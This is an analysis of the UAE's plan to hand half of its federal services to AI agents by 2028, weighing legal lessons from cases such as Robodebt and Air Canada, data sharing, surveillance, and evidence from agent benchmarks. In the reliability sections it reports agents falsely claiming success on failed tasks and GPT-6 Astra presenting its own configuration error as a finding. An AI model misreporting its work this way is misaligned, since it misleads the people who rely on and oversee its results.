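Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that individual appeals can do little about a mistake that a government repeats thousands of times. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two differed and the recipient did not supply better evidence, software spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

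Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income was A$26,000, so the program would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The government would then demand repayment of benefits she had been entitled to.

The program did this without AI. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A tribunal had started to cancel such debts in 2017, but each ruling settled only one person's case, and the government neither appealed nor changed the method. It stopped using income averaging in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case. The refunds and compensation came through class actions, including a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025. A royal commission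 gave the fullest explanation in 2023, calling the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

If an update makes the UAE's tax agent misread one company's dates, it will misread other companies' dates too. If 3,000 companies got a wrong bill and 5 per cent appealed successfully, the other 2,850 would still have paid. They could not easily sue together, because the UAE's federal courts have no equivalent of the Australian class action.

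The tax authority could adopt a rule that whenever it cancels a decision because of an agent's error, it must search for every other decision with the same error and correct those without waiting for an appeal. The Agent Control Tower's records should make this search much easier than it was in Australia. The authority could also suspend the requirement to pay first while it investigates.

### Air Canada's chatbot

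*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a much smaller case, about an organisation's responsibility for what its AI system tells people. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him.

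Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal replied that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, because the airline had failed to take reasonable care that the information was accurate. The chatbot's statement did not bind Air Canada as a contract would.

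The ruling has no force in the UAE, and even Canadian courts do not have to follow it. But suppose Mira, the government's planned personal assistant, tells the exporter that it has 60 working days to contest the fine, when it has only 40. The exporter applies on day 50, and the tax authority rejects the request as late. By the tribunal's reasoning, the government could not avoid responsibility by blaming Mira or the company that built it.

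The remedy would be more complicated than in Canada because an airline can make an exception to its own fare rules, while a tax authority cannot simply ignore a deadline set by law. The tax law does let the authority extend this deadline for reasons listed in its regulations, and the government could add wrong advice from an official AI system to that list. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so Mira should let people save dated copies of its answers.

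### Sharing data between government bodies

At the April meeting where the government announced the 50 per cent target, the Cabinet also approved two policies on the data agents will use. The first makes digital records the official source of core data for government services. The second is based on collecting data once and using it securely across organisations. It covers federal bodies, the governments of the emirates and the private sector, according to Dubai Media Office.

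These policies might have prevented the exporter's fine. If the tax agent could get the departure date from the customs database, it would not have to interpret a scanned form, and the company would not have to submit the same paper twice.

But shared records can also spread a mistake. Suppose the economy ministry's agent delays a permit renewal because of the fine, and a bank refuses a loan for the same reason. If the tax authority then cancels the fine, somebody has to correct the ministry's and the bank's copies of the record too. The data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but this right doesn't apply to government bodies. The sharing policy could fill this gap by requiring each body to record where it got its data and to update its copy when the source changes.

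### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority is the natural body to enforce such a requirement. The government announced it on 14 June 2026, merging the government's AI office, the telecoms regulator's digital government arm and the UAE Data Office.

Its mandate is broad. According to Dubai Media Office, it will lead the national AI strategy, propose legislation, run national data platforms and oversee the design and delivery of digital services. It is also supposed to increase the digital economy's contribution to GDP. At the same time, it will set standards for AI and data and ensure that federal entities comply with them.

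MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East calls this a "dual mandate" to speed up the adoption of AI and to govern it. The two goals can conflict. If the authority found that a FedAI agent had sent out 3,000 wrong tax bills, publishing the finding would embarrass its chairman, Omar Al Olama, whose team launched FedAI. The United States had a similar problem with its Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974.

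Work on AI and digital government could also crowd out the enforcement of data protection within the merged organisation, according to Morgan Lewis. On paper, the merger also removed an independent regulator. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) created the Data Office and gave it financial and administrative independence and the power to investigate and handle complaints.

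The Data Office never became fully operational, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out, so residents have not lost a working regulator. The firm thinks the conditions for progress on data protection now exist for the first time. An authority with technical staff and direct access to the Cabinet may well achieve more than an independent office that hardly functioned.

It is less clear what the authority can do to a ministry that ignores its standards. Al Tamimi & Co.'s *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data* says the authority's significance will depend on whether it gets powers to make rules, supervise and enforce. The government could keep the merged authority and still reduce the conflict by having the federal audit office check a sample of agents' decisions and publish the results.

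Standards also have to change what the software does. The experts in Computer Weekly warned in June that governance frameworks must develop from policy documents into operational controls. In the exporter's case, a useful control would prevent the software from issuing a fine until an official had opened the customs record. A policy requiring careful judgement would probably not have stopped the official with 60 drafts.

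### Surveillance

Human rights organisations worry that joined-up data could help the state watch its critics even if it works as intended. Human Rights Watch has accused the UAE authorities of using advanced technology to monitor public spaces, internet activity and people's phones. In 2016, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that someone had tried to put Pegasus spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, and thought the UAE government was probably responsible. The authorities arrested Mansoor in 2017, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison, partly over his social media posts.

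These concerns predate FedAI and are not evidence that ministries use its agents for surveillance. But agents could make surveillance far less work. An officer might need a day to piece together one person's tax, travel, health and residency records, while an agent with access to all four databases could do it for thousands of people overnight. The data protection law would not prevent this, because it excludes security authorities and other government bodies. Technical limits would help more, such as giving each agent access only to the records its task requires.

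The government says it can expand AI and protect people at the same time. It says the data sharing policy safeguards privacy and information security. Its AI charter lists privacy, transparency, human oversight and accountability among its principles, according to Gulf News' *Agentic AI*. In October, Al Olama said the UAE was combining wider use of agentic AI with the highest levels of governance, responsibility and protection of individuals, Sky News Arabia reported. These are policy commitments, which a resident would find hard to enforce in court.

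Limits on the press also make ordinary mistakes harder to find. Reporters Without Borders ranked the UAE 160th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2024. In Australia, people who had received Robodebt letters compared them online, and journalists reported the pattern years before the government admitted that the debts were unlawful. A similar campaign would be risky in the UAE, where people can be jailed under a 2021 cybercrime law for spreading false news or rumours online. Most residents are foreigners, who may also fear losing their right to stay.

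An exporter in Sharjah may therefore never learn that 2,999 other companies received the same wrong bill. The tax authority could make such errors known by publishing each quarter how many of each agent's decisions it reversed and why.

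## Whether the promised gains are plausible

The government promises faster, cheaper and more accurate services within two years. For that to happen, agents have to be able to do a ministry's work, and do it reliably when a case takes many steps. The time they save has to result in better service for the public. The government also has to extend agents that work in one office to the others by April 2028.

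There is much more published evidence on the first two premises than on the last two, and hardly any of it concerns government work.

### Can agents do office work?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and investigating data centres. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt without help, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

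In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They count that as a failure because a manager would have rejected or revised all of the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. A licensing agent would make the same kind of mistake if it failed to open an accountant's certificate and concluded that the accountant had no degree.

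*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. If Epoch scored both rounds the same way, the best result rose by 17 points in less than a month. Two Claude models also did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

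Epoch has dropped one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Ministries will probably also convert their work one step at a time, whatever the official count of converted services shows.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* covers work that is closer to handling licences and invoices than research and design are. Zapier, which sells office automation, puts an agent in a simulated company with emails, spreadsheets and customer records, and gives it one request. In a typical task, the agent has to mark a sale as won and notify the right team. Three customers have nearly the same name, some exchange rates are out of date, and the rule about whom to notify is in an old email. The agent passes only if every record and message is correct at the end.

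| Type of work | Best score | Similar federal work |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 68% | Public information campaigns |
| Operations | 68% | Internal requests and records |
| Finance | 65% | Invoices and payments |
| Sales | 59% | Little |
| Support | 46% | Call centres |
| Human resources | 43% | FAHR's personnel services |

The two lowest scores are in areas where the federal government has already introduced AI assistants. Those assistants may still work well, since a tool that only looks up a rule has a much easier job than the agents being scored. The scoring is also stricter than a ministry needs. Zapier counts a task as failed if the agent gets five of six things right, even though an official who fixes the sixth still saves time.

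According to Zapier, the best model overall on AutomationBench completed 56 per cent of tasks at a cost of $1.69 each. At that price, an agent is cheaper than a federal employee who spends five minutes on a case only if the employee costs more than about $20 an hour, as many probably do. But if a program already handles the case without staff, the agent saves no wages. Using agents for half of the 308 million digital transactions of 2025 would cost about $260 million a year at the same price, though a simple payment should cost far less than an AutomationBench task.

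Agents can't connect directly to some old government software, so they have to click through the screens like a person. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of this skill, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations. That speed would be fine for updating records overnight, but too slow for an employee with a caller on the line.

All these scores will probably look low by April 2028. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges to compare agents' work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index came out and, less than a year later, on 15.8 per cent. Many of the projects are in fields such as architecture and animation, so the scores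 are a poor guide to how well agents would do ministry work, but the speed of improvement is still relevant.

Sovereign hosting could hold FedAI back. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models performed poorly in Epoch's test even on clearly defined tasks, where the best closed models did well. Some ministry work may therefore be feasible on an American cloud well before it is feasible in a state data centre.

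Nobody has published a comparable test on government casework. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks released in November, deliberately excludes government. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they chose the fields where the most advanced models will have the greatest impact, and that many tasks aren't worth the price of such a model. The available evidence suggests that agents can already do a lot of well-defined office work if somebody checks it, but can't yet take over most jobs entirely.

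### Do they stay reliable over many steps?

Small error rates add up over a case with many steps, as they did in the comparison of open-weight and closed models. An agent that is right 99 per cent of the time at each step completes only about 82 per cent of 20-step cases without an error.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
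| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To get 99 of every 100 cases right over 20 steps, the agent could make only about one mistake in 2,000 steps. Adding checks is an easier way to get close to that. If the software caught nine out of ten mistakes as they happened and the agent then corrected them, reliability per step would rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the agent would get about 98 of every 100 cases right.

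The table assumes that mistakes are independent, like rolls of a die. Toloka, a company that sells AI testing, has evidence that they often aren't. Its June 2026 study, *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, tested 28 models on tasks from airlines, logistics, bank personnel departments and other businesses. Each model tried every task five times and got credit for a task only if all five attempts were correct. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 57.8 per cent.

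When a model failed a task that it had solved on another attempt, it repeated the identical error 74.5 per cent of the time. The overall result could have come from occasional slips, since a model that failed one attempt in ten at random would score about 59 per cent on this test. Because the errors tend to repeat, asking the agent to try again won't help applicants much, but auditors can find a repeated mistake in a small set of test cases before the service opens.

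A second model may not catch the mistake either. Toloka found that when models from two different companies failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent expected by chance. So if the Agent Control Tower uses another company's model as its auditor, the audit will be less independent than it appears.

The errors were concentrated in the steps that require reading a policy. Fable 5 filled in 96 per cent of fields correctly when it only had to look something up, such as a date or an amount, but 76 per cent when it had to apply a rule. Suppose the invented accountancy licence needs five looked-up facts and one judgement, such as whether half-time work counts in full. If errors are independent and occur at those rates, the agent would get about 62 of 100 cases entirely right. If an official made the judgement correctly each time,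 the figure would rise to 82. If a conventional program also checked the five facts against government records, nearly all the cases would be right.

That design is sensible, but it saves less labour than the wording about autonomous decisions implies. Toloka's tasks are also harder than many government transactions. A passport renewal with clean records, for example, may need no judgement.

When the models in Toloka's test misjudged how strongly to react, they did too little 63 per cent of the time, for example by not passing a serious case to a person. In a ministry, such errors would make an agent look better than it is, because nobody complains about a tax return that the agent wrongly closed.

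Agents also tend to report success when they have failed. In one analysis of earlier models, Zapier found that they did this in 72 to 91 per cent of failures, depending on the model. A ministry that relied on agents' own reports would therefore overcount the cases it had completed. Automated graders can also overestimate success. The Center for AI Safety's grader for the Remote Labor Index accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 per cent.

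People also miss mistakes that are stated confidently. Fortune (2026) notes that Deloitte produced reports full of fabrications for government clients in Australia and Canada. An academic noticed invented references in the Australian report after the department had published it.

Some evidence counts against the most pessimistic version of the arithmetic. On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken the human professional longer. One reason may be that work with many steps for a person can have few for an AI model. Another is that agents can go back and fix their mistakes. The Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each piece of work until that agent accepted it, which improved the results. Engineers can therefore make agents more reliable over many steps, but they have to do it service by service, and they will have the most trouble with each service's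 rules.

### Wrong answers about voting

Mira is supposed to answer questions as well as carry out transactions. The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a large test of how well general chatbots explain public procedures.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a study of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The researchers took common voter questions word for word from Google's search suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9 per cent of the answers about how to vote in an October sample were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 per cent, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

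Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). A separate review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found error rates of up to 48 per cent on basic information (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*).

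Mira's task should be easier. American voting rules differ from state to state, and the chatbots had to find them among news stories and old web pages, whereas Mira could answer from a single set of current federal rules. Britain tried that design in 2023 with GOV.UK Chat, which answered questions using the government's own website. Nearly 70 per cent of surveyed users found the answers useful, but the Government Digital Service, which built the chatbot, concluded that the answers weren't yet accurate enough for an official site. Models have improved a lot since then, and a ministry could repeat the trial in a few weeks.

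The results by language are a more direct warning. Gardner reported that 32 per cent of the Spanish attempts at the same voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 per cent of the English attempts. Most UAE residents are foreigners, and many are more comfortable in Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam or Tagalog than in Arabic or English. Mira could have a high average accuracy and still give poor service to the people who most need help with an official form.

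### Does saved time become better service?

The largest government trials so far have tested assistants, which draft and summarise for an employee, rather than agents that complete cases. Between October and December 2024, 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations used Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to the Government Digital Service's June 2025 findings, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82 per cent said they wouldn't want to go back to working without it.

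If all 80,000 of the UAE's federal employees saved 26 minutes in an eight-hour day, the time saved would equal the work of about 4,300 people. That 5 per cent gain would be worthwhile, but it is far below the capacity of 800,000 employees that the training programme is supposed to produce.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade examined its own part of the trial more closely. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 30 per cent of them to randomly selected staff and the rest to volunteers, and 300 users agreed to let evaluators analyse their data. In the evaluation, published in August 2025, 72 per cent of users were satisfied with Copilot. It helped them summarise reports and write emails faster and better, though it saved very little time on emails. Users made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster than colleagues without Copilot, but the slides were worse. They also analysed data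 in Excel more slowly and less accurately. The evaluators did not find evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

The two results are compatible. Someone can save 20 minutes on a summary and spend them on a better briefing, a longer break or a meeting, none of which would necessarily show up in a department's output. People's estimates of the time they save are also unreliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in early 2025. They believed AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. Newer tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people are probably no better at estimating their own time.

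Later trials have mostly used the weaker method of relying on users' own reports. In October 2025 the British government announced that more than 30,000 health service workers in 90 organisations had tried Copilot. It put the average saving at 43 minutes a day, based largely on what users reported.

Better data come from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that users of AI chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time and that the chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. The study covers chatbots up to 2024. Agents could have larger effects, because an agent that finishes a case frees all the time an official would have spent on it, in a single block that a manager can reassign.

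Trials of such agents with the public have only started. In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant on GOV.UK, beginning with advice and support for job seekers. A pilot like this could measure an outcome that matters to them, such as how many weeks they take to find a job. The UAE's industry ministry has come closer to that kind of measure than the Copilot trials did, because it cut the time an investor waits from five days to five minutes. However, agents may not explain most of that cut.

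Some of the saved time may also go to handling extra demand. Few people would spend an hour filing a grievance over a small fine, but if their own AI agent can write one in seconds, the ministry may receive ten times as many. Most of those people would be better off because they could challenge a bad decision, but officials would have no spare time left.

The third premise is the weakest of the four so far. It becomes much more plausible if a ministry decides in advance how to use the saved hours, for example to halve the queue of difficult cases, and then checks whether the queue shrank.

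### Can pilots spread across government in two years?

The UAE has some advantages in carrying out this plan. Its federal workforce is smaller than that of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions alone. Ministers can take disputes about data or money to one council, and no election will interrupt the project. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the teams in the 50 entities receive continuing support, with central oversight of their progress.

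The UAE also has a working digital identity system, UAE Pass. An AI agent can't safely renew a passport without confirming who is asking, so a country without such a system would have to spend much of a two-year rollout building one. Britain's attempt, GOV.UK Verify, aimed for 25 million users by 2020 but had 3.6 million in early 2019.

Federal entities delivered 471 digital projects in 2025, according to Dubai Media Office. To reach half of the 1,633 digital services by the end of April 2028, they would have to convert about 540 services a year from now on, even if each of the 50 sprints produced one. That is only about 15 per cent more than the 2025 project total. But those projects could include anything from a new app to a redesigned web page, and the teams needed for the agents are also busy connecting every service to Mira.

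The UAE has met hard administrative deadlines before. The six Gulf states agreed in 2016 to introduce value added tax, and only the UAE and Saudi Arabia started in January 2018. The UAE's new tax authority registered companies and collected returns online from the beginning. But it is harder to tell whether a service has moved to AI agents than whether a company is charging a tax, because a service can look converted while officials still do nearly all the work.

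### What ADNOC's experience adds

Officials' favourite domestic example is ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company. Its head, Sultan Al Jaber, said it had trained 20,000 employees to get its 3,000 active agentic models, or about one for every seven people trained. At the same rate, the federal training programme would produce about 12,000 small tools.

According to Dubai Media Office, Al Jaber also put "Agentic AI utilisation" at 80 per cent over 90 days. This could mean that 80 per cent of the trained employees opened an agent at least once, that 80 per cent of the agents ran, or that people used them on most working days. In any of these cases, the figure doesn't show how much money or time ADNOC saved or how often the agents made mistakes.

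The figures are still good evidence that a large Emirati state organisation can get agents into everyday use. They are weaker evidence that the government can do so within two years, because ADNOC began building its digital systems long before it had agents. It opened Panorama, a command centre that gathers data from across the company, in 2017. A ministry's mistakes can also hurt people outside the organisation, since a family may lose its income because of an agent's error, whereas ADNOC loses its own money when a procurement agent chooses a bad supplier.

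### The record of large IT programmes

Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier examined 1,471 IT projects for *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). On average, the projects cost 27 per cent more than planned. But one in six overran by far more, costing three times its budget on average and taking almost 70 per cent longer than planned. If the Agentic AI Project ran that late, it would reach its target around September 2029.

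The UAE's plan may turn out differently from those projects, because a ministry can launch one agent, learn from it and then launch another, whereas many of the worst failures switched everything over at once. FedAI's shared platform is most like a traditional large IT project, since a delay to it would hold up every ministry that depends on it.

Canada's Phoenix pay system is the most relevant failure. The government wanted to save C$70 million a year by paying about 290,000 public employees through one system. IBM, now a FedAI partner, adapted the software for the government. The government cut experienced pay staff before the system worked. To stay on schedule and within budget, the managers removed important functions and cancelled a pilot that could have revealed the problems, then launched the system in 2016. By the middle of 2017, about 150,000 employees were waiting for pay problems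 to be fixed, and the errors added up to more than C$520 million. Canada's auditor general called the project an "incomprehensible failure" and blamed the managers more than the software.

Strong central authority would not have prevented this, and could have made it worse, because the managers' mistake was sacrificing quality to meet the deadline. The UAE's plan to expand in phases after assessing results is a good safeguard against that mistake if ministers are willing to let a phase run late.

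Pilots can also succeed without being expanded. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in 2023 and found that 37 per cent were using AI, typically for only one or two purposes, while 70 per cent were piloting or planning more. Old computer systems are one reason. The British government estimated in 2024 that 28 per cent of central government's systems were outdated. The UAE built most of its digital services more recently, so it should have fewer outdated systems. Its Cabinet has also just approved moving the federal finance and personnel systems to a modern cloud.

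By April 2028, nearly every federal entity will probably be using agents, and simple, busy services will probably rely on them heavily. It is much less likely that agents will by then decide cases on their own in half of all services and that someone outside the ministries will have measured their accuracy. Either outcome could satisfy some official wording of the target.

### Is the UAE the first?

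Whether the UAE is the first government to do this depends on how the claim is defined. Ukraine already launched a national agent for the public in September 2025. Diia.AI, an assistant on its government portal, could issue an income certificate within the conversation, and Ukrainian officials called it the first national AI agent in the world to deliver a government service. Mira is due to open to the public 18 months after Diia.AI's launch, though with a longer list of services.

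The federal government also has a domestic rival in Abu Dhabi, which plans to have a fully "AI-native" government by 2027, a year before the federal deadline. In October 2025 the emirate presented TAMM AutoGov as the world's first AI public servant. The service automatically renews licences and pays bills for residents who agree to it.

The United States has given more government employees access to AI. In December 2025 the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform that began with Google's Gemini, to about three million military and civilian personnel, nearly 40 times the UAE's federal workforce. But an officer who uses Gemini to draft a memo has not changed how the department works, and giving employees access is much easier than moving operations to AI agents.

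None of these three governments has promised to move half of its services and operations to agents by a fixed date. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says the UAE's effort stands out for its scale and speed, which is a fair description of the plan. Ukraine's first service was far smaller, but residents could use it the day the government announced it.
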